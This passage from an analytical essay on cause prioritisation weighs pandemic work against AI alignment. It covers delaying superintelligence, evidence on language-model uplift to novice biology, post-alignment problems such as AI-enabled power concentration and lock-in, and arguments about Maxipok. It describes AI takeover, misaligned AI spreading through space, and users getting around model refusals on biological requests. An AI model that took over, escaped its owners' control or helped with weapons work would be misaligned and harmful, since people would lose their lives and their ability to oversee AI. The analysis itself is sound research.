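This redundancy premise adds a second factor to the value of the grant, besides the chance that alignment succeeds:

value of the grant = *d* × *s* × *A* × *F*.

As before, *A* is the chance that alignment succeeds and *F* is the value of the future if it does. Here *d* is how far the grant would cut the pandemic risk in a century without advanced AI. The new factor, *s*, is the share of that risk which still counts. If *b* is the share that falls before aligned AI arrives, and *m* is the fraction of the later risk that aligned AI leaves in place, then

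*s* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*.

Suppose the pandemic risk without advanced AI would be 3 per cent, spread evenly over the next hundred years, and the grant would cut it by a tenth throughout. The grant would then raise the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose aligned AI would arrive in 20 years and remove nine tenths of the later risk. Then *b* is 0.2, *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.28, so the gain falls to 0.084 points. If alignment has an even chance of succeeding, the gain halves to 0.042 points. In this example, redundancy reduces the grant's value more than the danger of misaligned AI does.

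The table gives *s* for other assumptions.

| Aligned AI arrives in | It removes all later risk | It leaves a tenth | It leaves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 15% | 53% |
| 20 years | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 50 years | 50% | 55% | 75% |

The chance of successful alignment usually lowers the value of all non-AI work by the same proportion, but *s* can differ from one risk to another. Asteroid risk is spread evenly over time, so very little of it falls in the next 20 years. If the danger of nuclear war is greatest in the next two decades, a much larger share of that risk falls in that period. The premise can therefore change how a donor ranks pandemics, war and asteroids.

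As with *A*, she must not apply *s* to a forecast that already accounts for it. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics may be one such forecast.

### Would a delay make humanity safer?

If aligned AI would end the other dangers, delaying it prolongs humanity's exposure to them. But delay also gives researchers more time to work on alignment. McAleese weighs these effects using a distinction from Bostrom. A **state risk**, such as the risk from asteroids, builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A **step risk** comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not add to it.

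McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He takes the state risks from Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. These add up to about 0.003 per cent a year, about 300 times less than the yearly reduction in risk from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, humanity should delay building superintelligence.

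Other new technologies also bring step risks. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. These risks are the best argument for developing superintelligence quickly. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it could guide humanity through the later transitions, which humanity would otherwise have to survive unaided. McAleese replies that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, a policy called differential technological development.

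His rule is that delay helps if the AI risk falls by more each year than the other risks add. The survival formula favours delay more than his rule does, because in some of the futures where a pandemic ends humanity during the wait, AI would have done so anyway. If the AI risk is 50 per cent, a year's delay that lowers it by one percentage point is worthwhile unless the other dangers have at least about a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity that year.

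Suppose that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it builds superintelligence now, and that aligned AI would end all other risks. The table gives the chance of survival if humanity waits two years.

| Other risks per year | AI risk falls 1 point a year | AI risk falls 0.1 points a year | AI risk does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.9% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 1% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
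| 2% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Ord's figures for the other risks, spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.09 per cent a year, which is close to the figure in the first row. At that rate, even slow progress on alignment justifies waiting. If the other risks were ten times higher, progress would have to be much faster to justify it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. On McAleese's numbers, a two-year slowdown would add nearly two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. But the estimate of one point a year is a guess from 2022, and it assumes that researchers use the time well. A slowdown by a few companies might not delay superintelligence at all if their competitors carried on. McAleese also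 warns that if computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during a delay, more groups will be able to build superintelligence afterward, including some that can't afford a safety team.

Pandemic work makes delay safer. In the first column of the table, a two-year delay does slight harm if the other risks are 2 per cent a year, but helps if someone has halved them. McAleese lists research on other existential risks among the actions most likely to do good whatever happens, partly because it might let humanity postpone superintelligence safely. A slowdown also makes pandemic work more valuable, because it lengthens the period in which people must protect themselves. If the risk is the same every year, moving the arrival of aligned AI from 5 years away to 7 adds 40 per cent to the total risk before arrival, while moving it from 50 to 52 adds only 4 per cent.

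### AI as a cause of biological risk

We have so far assumed that the pandemic risk is the same every year, whatever happens in AI. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes this, and argues against hurrying to build superintelligence for protection from engineered plagues. Its author believes that nobody today knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that people probably will within a hundred years, even without AI. If AI fits a century of scientific progress into the next decade, that knowledge could exist by 2036.

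AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the essay, this is probably not enough. Users find ways around refusals, and even if one company is careful, its competitors may not be. Perfect refusals would still not solve the larger problem, because general progress in biology makes dangerous knowledge easier to acquire even if no AI helps make a weapon.

The argument affects *s*. Suppose the 3 per cent pandemic risk depends on how far biology has advanced, and AI brings a century of advances in the ten years before aligned superintelligence arrives. Then all 3 percentage points of risk fall before its arrival, compared with 0.3 if the risk were spread evenly over a hundred years. Pandemic work would then lose none of its value even if the redundancy premise were entirely true, provided the protection was ready in time.

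Fast AI progress would shorten the period of raised biological risk, but it would also leave little time to solve alignment, as in the earlier example. The essay adds that people who think an AI takeover unlikely tend to expect slower progress, which would mean a longer period after AI has advanced the field of biology but before it can prevent a plague.

Several readers replied that AI would also speed up protection. One gave the example of computer security, where a powerful model can find weaknesses in software but also help repair them, so even a small head start lets defenders fix what an attacker would find. The essay had set aside the balance between attack and defence, arguing that the risk must rise from zero once the knowledge exists. That is correct, but it doesn't show how far the risk rises, which a donor needs to know.

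Biology may favour attackers more than computing does. Another reader thought that defenders would win in computer security, but that nobody knows whether they would in biology and what people do know is discouraging. He thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, and he wanted serious investment in filtering air and monitoring sewage for new pathogens. Yet he also accused the essay of an "isolated demand for rigor", since the internet had made biological attacks easier too and few people would have shut it down for that reason. Even if the essay is inconsistent in this way, its claim about biology could still be true.

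A third reader objected that society has more choices than speeding AI up or slowing it down. Governments and companies could direct AI towards detecting outbreaks and the early stages of an attack, which might gain considerable time. Britain has begun something similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, its new AI Biosecurity Lab aims to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

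### If the danger is the power itself

The essay accepts that a superintelligence in control of the world could end biological risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, has a deeper objection to the redundancy premise. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, and that whether people or the AI wield it matters less.

Nielsen's argument starts from what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody has found one yet, but a system that greatly speeds up science might find one soon. People also can't easily keep the useful discoveries and avoid the dangerous ones. For example, quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

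An aligned AI might refuse to help a would-be mass murderer. Nielsen thinks such refusals are unstable, because armies, open-source groups and others will want systems without those limits and can adapt existing ones cheaply. Building an AI that understands the world is also a clearer goal than building one that respects limits that people disagree about. So unless one organisation dominates everyone else, many parties will have superintelligence, and some will use it against others.

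Someone must also want to do the harm. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s with chemical and biological weapons. Manheim, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, stresses that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it and those who do rarely have the skill. If lack of skill has held such people back, AI could matter a great deal by supplying it, even though there are few of them.

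Nielsen's argument implies that *m* in the formula could be greater than 1. Suppose aligned AI arrives in 20 years and the pandemic risk then doubles, because many more people can create new pathogens. Then *s* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2, or 1.8, so the grant is worth nearly twice what it would be without advanced AI. This assumes the grant protects against the new pathogens as well as it does against the old ones. Air filters might, but a vaccine against one known virus probably would not.

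Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that humanity usually solves the problems new technologies create as they arise, and would have superintelligence to help. It could control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and use the police and intelligence agencies. He expects this to work well at first but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability. He also imagines a sceptic who points out that people in 5000 BCE would have expected a thousandfold increase in each person's destructive power to bring ruin, but laws and governments improved. Nielsen agrees that these improvements helped a lot but thinks it foolish to assume that laws and governments will improve fast enough again.

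He also argues that work on alignment can hasten the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell. His example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed for alignment. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the public and so helped start the present race. He therefore prefers work that builds governance and defences outside the AI companies. Some readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He denies this and says that control over AI may be necessary for safety but not enough for it.

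The example shows that alignment research can speed up AI, but it doesn't show that such research usually does more harm than good. If misaligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity, a technique that removes a large part of that risk could be worth some acceleration. Nielsen's case is stronger against the assumption that solving alignment would remove the other risks. For the redundancy premise to hold, aligned AI must also be controlled by people who use it to stop others and can do so without becoming a danger themselves. Otherwise, an obedient AI may leave in place any risk that its owners have no interest in removing.

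### Evidence on AI and biological risk

AI could raise biological risk by advancing science, as the essay predicts, or by helping unskilled people use what scientists already know. Researchers have mainly measured the second effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

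Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without them, a difference that could easily be chance. People with the models did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

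So the trial is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also simpler than real ones in some respects, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models' safety filters were switched off, though, so refusals probably don't explain the weak result.

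The models had seemed much more capable in written tests. One of the trial's authors notes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skills that people learn through practice. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The cause of the gap matters for the forecast because better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't so easily give a novice manual skills.

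The effect is already large on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of a practical virology test, while novices with AI scored 28 per cent and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices evidently didn't use the models as well as they could have, so people with some training, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, may gain more.

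Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that success at planning changes little because so many physical steps remain. If an attack requires seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the attack has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Help with one step can at most double that chance. But if AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all seven would rise about tenfold, to 8 per cent. Hong and colleagues' results show no sign of such compounding. They estimated a 1.3-fold improvement in completing all three core tasks together, although with very wide uncertainty.

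AI developers' own, more recent findings suggest greater capability. In an Anthropic test, PhD-level biologists who had Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans seemed fully workable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update to that threshold since the previous report, so judgments from different dates may not be comparable.

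Skilled users have also sought such help outside tests. In September, Anthropic said its older models could not meaningfully assist a skilled person with dangerous biological research but that its newer ones could handle far more complex work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic had banned several scientists whose research might have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five such cases. The company said the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but that it could not show that the scientists meant harm or that anyone would have built a weapon.

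The newest test of novices is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection, an AI developer, compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, by asking a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also measures only what Beam adds to a model that people can already use, so a series of such tests could each show a small increase while the total grew large. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

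No one has yet published a randomised laboratory trial of the 2026 models. On the best reading of the evidence, AI has made biological planning much easier and laboratory work perhaps a little easier, especially for people who already have some skill. None of these studies measures the risk of extinction. Following known instructions for a known virus is also very different from inventing one that could kill everyone, so the trials provide little evidence about whether AI-driven science will make that possible.

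### Quick protections and slow ones

If aligned AI may arrive soon, a donor should ask how long each protection takes to build. The table gives the share of the years before aligned AI arrives in which a protection would be working. The building times are illustrative.

| Time to build | Aligned AI arrives in 5 years | In 15 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (a stockpile of masks) | 80% | 93% | 98% |
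| 10 years (air filters in most public buildings) | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| 25 years (a new system of international inspection) | 0% | 0% | 38% |

Suppose the donor thinks the three arrival dates are equally likely and the pandemic risk is the same every year until then. The masks would provide 19 years of protection on average, the filters about 12 and the inspections 5. To be the better choice for the same money, filters would have to cut the yearly risk about 1.6 times as much as masks, and inspections nearly four times as much. A good slow project could overcome these differences, because if aligned AI is 40 years away, many years will be left to protect.

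Quick protections do better if AI itself drives the risk. If the total risk before aligned AI arrives is the same whether that takes 5 years or 40, then to match the masks, the filters would have to cut the risk 2.5 times as much, and the inspections about seven times as much. People could also start or expand screening of synthetic DNA orders and monitoring of sewage for new pathogens within a few years.

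If timelines are short, the value of slow work depends on what aligned AI would leave undone. If it could finish a 25-year vaccine programme in a month, scientists who begin that programme today will probably achieve little that lasts. International inspections, however, require governments to agree to them, which better technology does not guarantee. If Nielsen is right, inspections would be needed most after superintelligence arrives. A donor who takes his view seriously can fund them even if she expects superintelligence within five years, while one who accepts the redundancy premise should fund them only if she thinks aligned AI is decades away.

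Many slow projects can also provide some of their benefit early. A programme to filter the air in every public building could begin with hospitals and airports, and those filters would be running within a year or two, even if the rest took a decade.

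## What gains priority if alignment is assumed to be solved?

International inspections are not the only work that could still matter after superintelligence arrives. A donor who pictures a world where developers have solved alignment will find other problems that better technology doesn't remove. **Post-alignment problems** are the ways in which advanced AI could ruin or waste the future even if it does what its developers intend. They include:

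- Concentration of power. A leader with obedient AI soldiers and workers would need nobody else's cooperation, so a small group could seize control and keep it permanently.
- Conflict between groups that each have obedient AI. Rivals could still fight, and they might destroy what they were competing for or carry out terrible threats.
- The treatment of digital minds. If some AI systems can suffer and the law treats them as property, most of the minds that ever exist could have bad lives.
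- Early lock-in of poor values. The first institutions that AI enforces could make one generation's moral mistakes permanent.

Whether aligned AI would solve these problems depends on whose wishes it follows. AI companies mostly train their models to do what users ask, because customers pay for that and people can easily judge whether, for example, code works. Training a model to make society just is much harder, because people disagree about justice and nobody can check the answers. Aligning AI with the values people would hold after long reflection is harder still, because people may reject those values when they hear them. Companies and armies with obedient AI will probably use it for profit or victory unless something restrains them.

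### Survival multiplied by quality

Work on these problems mostly makes the surviving future better, rather than making survival more likely. A simple way to compare the two comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), part of a series of essays by the research organisation of that name:

value of the future = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless. *F* is the average quality of the future if humanity does, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

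Suppose the chance of survival, *S*, is 80 per cent, and the quality of the future if we survive, *F*, is on average 10 per cent of the best possible. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best one on average. Adding one percentage point to *S* raises this to 8.1 per cent, while adding one to *F* raises it to 8.8 per cent, a gain eight times as large.

Raising the quality of the future by one point adds 0.8 to its expected value if humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but only 0.2 if the chance is 20 per cent, because a better future is worth nothing if humanity doesn't survive. People who become more optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to work on post-alignment problems, just as they have more reason to work on pandemics.

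There is also more room to improve quality. Removing all the risk would raise the value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent, but achieving the best future whenever humanity survives would raise it from 8 to 80, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes these figures as close to his own views and notes that raising quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

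| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Value of a point of quality, compared with a point of survival | Value of perfect quality, compared with certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

Forethought favours the higher end of this range and thinks poor quality is a problem roughly 100 times as large as the risk of catastrophe. This estimate depends on *F*, which nobody can measure. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would be most of what anyone could hope for might put *F* at 80 per cent. The two problems are then equally large if the chance of survival is also 80 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe is four times as large a problem if that chance is 50 per cent.

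Forethought also gives a version of Trammell's argument that the worlds a project saves may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future of 19 per cent quality, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a future of 1 per cent quality. The averages are again 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent quality. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the futures a project saves have an average quality of only 1.9 per cent, and preventing catastrophes is worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest.

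The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than anyone now expects, dangerous AI might arrive sooner and more suddenly, but the same computing power could also support a much better future. The worlds most in need of saving would then be the most valuable. Forethought thinks its first argument is stronger but admits that this is debatable.

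### Room for improvement and tractability

The factor of 36 compares eliminating the risk of catastrophe with raising the quality of the future to its maximum, and no donor can buy either. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a grant could either cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points or raise quality by 0.001 percentage points. At 80 per cent survival and 10 per cent quality, cutting the risk adds 0.001 points to the value of the future, while raising quality adds 0.0008. The donor should therefore cut the risk, even though quality has far more room for improvement.

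Forethought says that if its case fails, tractability is probably the reason. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

Work on quality is difficult partly for the same reasons it is neglected. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably support more spending on survival as they learn about the risks. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills every American is worth over $1 trillion. There is no comparable demand for using distant star systems well, so Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected. The lack of demand also means that advocates have to persuade people to care about something new, and sometimes to act against their own interests, as people might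 have to if AI systems deserved rights.

A foundation can stockpile masks or fund alignment research without anyone's agreement, but rights for AI systems and rules for space need legislation, and often treaties. Forethought replies that people have done so little work on these problems that nobody can be confident progress is hard. That is a good reason to fund a trial, but not to move most of a budget.

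### Is it enough to minimise existential risk?

Bostrom proposed a rule, **Maxipok**, that would let the donor avoid estimating *F*. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the earlier example of a strong world government, following Maxipok would mean creating the government, even though this would leave the world worse off on balance.

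*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, which works well only if something like Dichotomy is true, meaning that futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good. The paper considers three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

Any decent civilisation may eventually become an excellent one, because as people grow rich, they satisfy their selfish wants and may spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to own more star systems than anyone else. People may also be wrong about what is good and fill the universe with temples to a favourite god. A dictator might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

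Value may also have a ceiling. A hundred billion happy people living in peace may seem close to the best possible world, even if a far larger population could exist. If so, most futures that avoid catastrophe might come close to the ceiling. The paper replies that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Futures could then vary enormously in how bad they are, and even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, but maxipok doesn't allow for either possibility.

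The last reason is almost the opposite. The best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that every future except the very best is almost worthless by comparison. There is some evidence for this from a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. The paper takes no side on this question.

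It then gives two general arguments against Dichotomy. Different groups may divide the universe's resources between them. If one group controls 30 per cent and uses it perfectly, while the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the best possible one. Giving that group a slightly larger share would make the future slightly better, so values between the two extremes are possible.

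The other argument is that even someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably true should give some weight to views on which futures vary smoothly. If a donor is 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy, a project that does good only if Dichotomy is false still has a fifth of the expected value it would have if Dichotomy were certainly false, which may be a lot.

This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be vastly better under Dichotomy, the donor might reasonably act as if it were true. The paper answers that nobody has a reliable way to compare value across moral theories, and that some methods let the theory with the most extreme claims outweigh all the others.

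### Would other improvements last?

Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe will fade over millions of years. The paper argues that this supports a narrower rule, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. An AI takeover might kill every human and still leave such a civilisation, so the narrower rule would not favour alignment research, which Ord considers the top priority.

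According to the paper, permanent lock-in this century is also at least as likely as extinction. Human rulers eventually die, and their successors may change course, but an AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original's. The first division of space might also last, because the distances between stars could make an established settlement very hard to conquer.

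Short-lived events could also matter if they happen just before a lock-in. For example, a dictator might secure power for 10 years, use that time to find a way to rule for another 20, and then obtain AI that makes the regime permanent.

These mechanisms show how an early decision could have permanent effects, but they don't show that anyone today can predict which decisions will have good effects. A commenter in a 2025 online debate asked for an example of work from 20 years earlier that was aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. Few fields could easily meet that test, and it would be even harder to meet over a million years.

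The best defence of Maxipok relies on this difficulty and doesn't need Dichotomy. Extinction is clearly permanent, and most moral views count it as bad. An attempt to improve a distant future may do much good or harm, but if nobody can tell which, its expected effect may be close to zero. Tremlett (2025), in the debate's main *Discussion Thread*, adds that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. On this view, people should ensure that humanity survives and leave the choice of future to wiser successors.

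Maxipok also supports preventing some outcomes that humanity would survive. Suppose the future's expected value is 10 per cent of the value of the best possible future, and a permanent dictatorship would reduce that to 1 per cent. The dictatorship would destroy nine tenths of the future's expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe by Greaves' definition, and a follower of Maxipok should try to prevent it. In Forethought's model, the same dictatorship counts as survival with poor quality, because a future is a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether preventing such a dictatorship counts as reducing existential risk or as improving the futures in which humanity survives.

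Maxipok still fails when an action has a smaller but foreseeable effect on quality, as in the world government example. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes replacing it with the broader aim of preventing bad lock-ins and improving any that happen.

### Can people solve these problems in time?

One critic argues that ordinary research won't solve post-alignment problems if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Some of them are philosophical, and philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years. There are also several problems, and failure on any one of them could be catastrophic. If there were five, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of a solution in time, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of solving them all. (These figures are invented.) The critic considers four alternatives:

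| Alternative | Main difficulties |
|---|---|
| Look for research that would help with all the problems at once | This soon stops being useful, because people eventually have to choose a plan and follow it |
| Pause frontier AI until people know how to solve the problems | A worldwide pause is hard to achieve, and people may not use the time well, since most care little about problems such as AI welfare |
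| Build human-level AI, and use it to solve the problems before anyone builds superintelligence | Developers would probably have to pause at the right moment, and AI may become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy |
| Steer superintelligence towards solving the problems | Nobody can judge philosophical answers well enough to train AI on them, and AI companies would have to adopt the method |

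The critic thinks a pause is the best of these, while doubting that it is achievable or would even help.

One reader replied that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the remaining problems, and that if its values were bad, nothing people had done about those problems would help. The reader concluded that alignment would still be the most important problem. Another reader added that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can.

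The critic answered that "alignment" can mean either that AI works out what is right and acts on it, or that AI does what people want. Almost everyone in the field works on the second, which won't necessarily solve moral problems. The critic points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers think it is wrong. A superintelligence might agree with them and still run the farms because its owners told it to.

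If alignment is solved, superintelligence could probably solve the problems that remain, but its owners may not want it to. Early work is therefore most useful where the people in control would not ask for a solution, or where they will make permanent decisions before AI can advise them. Preventing an AI-assisted military coup meets both conditions. Setting rules for distant space meets them less well, since those decisions may come after superintelligence, when far more AI labour will be available to study them. Forethought accepts that this later labour sharply reduces the value of some early work, but thinks that in many cases the value could still be very high after a 90 per cent cut.

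People can stop others from making permanent mistakes without first solving ethics. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. These measures keep the choice open, so they are useful even if the critic is right that research will take too long. But they require governments to agree, and a ban could become a lasting mistake if nobody could later lift it.

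### Would another civilisation take humanity's place?

The possibility of alien civilisations could make preventing extinction less valuable relative to improving the quality of the future. Forethought thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If they used its resources as well as we would, human extinction would lose only about half as much long-term value as people usually assume.

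Maxime Riché has proposed a stronger version, the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, under which little value is lost if humanity never spreads through space. He estimates that other civilisations would eventually take at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used, and assumes they would create 90 per cent as much value from each unit. Together, these figures imply that others would replace about 75 per cent of humanity's long-term value. He calls the hypothesis "75% correct" in this case, but the figure is a share of value, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

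If only 25 per cent of the value is lost when humanity dies out, preventing extinction by nuclear war or a pandemic does a quarter as much long-term good as it would if all the value were lost. A misaligned AI is worse than an empty Earth because it could spread through space and take the resources that other civilisations would have used well, so alignment research keeps its full value.

In one of Riché's scenarios, AI is aligned in two thirds of the futures in which a civilisation from Earth spreads through space. He assigns a value of 1 to each future with aligned AI. The table shows the gain from changing each probability by the same amount.

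| What the work changes | If no one replaces humanity | If others replace 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation from Earth becomes more likely to spread, as when people prevent a nuclear war | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A civilisation that spreads becomes more likely to have aligned AI | 1 | 1 |
| A misaligned AI becomes less likely to spread | 0 | 0.5 |

The advantage of alignment work over preventing a nuclear war grows from 1.5 times to 6 times. Efforts to stop a misaligned AI from spreading, which had no value before, become worth half as much as alignment work. The hypothesis, like the undetectable asteroid, doesn't affect the choice between work on nuclear war and work on pandemics.

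In his calculation, Riché assumes that nearly all value lies in settling space, that total wellbeing is what matters, and that a misaligned AI creates nothing of value itself. He also assumes that alien civilisations are no more likely to build aligned AI in the universes where humanity does. His estimate of 84 per cent depends on a form of decision theory in which people count the effects of their exact copies elsewhere making the same choice. A universe crowded with civilisations would contain more of these copies, so someone who rejects this reasoning has less reason to give such a universe extra weight.

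The figure for how well aliens would use resources is even less certain. Riché's 80 per cent range runs from a quarter as well as humanity to twice as well. At the low end, other civilisations would replace only 21 per cent of the lost value, so preventing a pandemic would keep most of its value. At the high end, they would create 1.7 times as much value as humanity, and preventing human extinction would be harmful in the long run. Because the implications vary so much within this range, funders shouldn't move much money on the basis of the estimate.

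The hypothesis does not reduce the value of saving people alive now either. A pandemic that killed everyone would be just as bad for them even if aliens later settled the galaxy. Riché also acknowledges that the hypothesis may change little in practice if people working on AI safety already concentrate on alignment.

### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, the EA Forum spent a week debating whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Users could vote anywhere from full agreement to full disagreement and change their votes during the week.

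The definition of "our" caused trouble because it covered all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI, so an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction. One participant found this so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it. Tremlett then suggested that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction, but a future with morally valuable digital minds should not. Riché pointed out that AI governance and technical alignment were among the most effective ways to improve futures in which extinction is avoided, so they belonged largely on that side of the question rather than with preventing extinction.

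Of 45 commenters whose votes appeared beside their comments, 28 leaned towards improving the future, 16 leaned towards preventing extinction, and one was exactly in the middle. Fifteen of the 45 were less than a third of the way from the middle to either end. The commenters may not have been typical of everyone who voted.

Many who preferred preventing extinction gave tractability as their reason. Buck, for example, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others thought extinction was one of the few events whose effects would certainly last.

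On the other side, some commenters thought that few people were working on the quality of the future. Others doubted that survival would be good at all if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Several cared mostly or only about preventing suffering, so they did not value a longer future in itself.

Participants also disagreed about the size of the risk. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of Forethought's essays with MacAskill, thought extinction, as the debate defined it, was far less than 1 per cent likely this century. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years above 50 per cent unless people did more to prevent it, and he thought many of his opponents would change sides if they accepted his estimate. In the *S* × *F* model, that estimate halves the value of improving the future.

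Another Forum user, jackva, objected that the answer would guide few decisions, because few projects clearly serve only one of the two goals. Efforts to prevent a great-power war, for instance, could both reduce the risk of extinction and make the surviving world better. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate people who might otherwise help.

Discussion of the subject resumed on the Forum in April 2026, when *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers to question Moorhouse about Forethought's essays. A month later, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gave the speed of AI progress and concern about government in the United States as possible reasons for the move towards other risks. Its author also found social explanations plausible, so she was unsure how far to change her own mind.

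## What do actual estimates and funding decisions show?

Most of the probabilities used so far were invented or came from Toby Ord. There are several other sets of estimates, and choosing a different one can change the comparison between two risks far more than the usual discount for background risk does.

### Estimates of the main dangers

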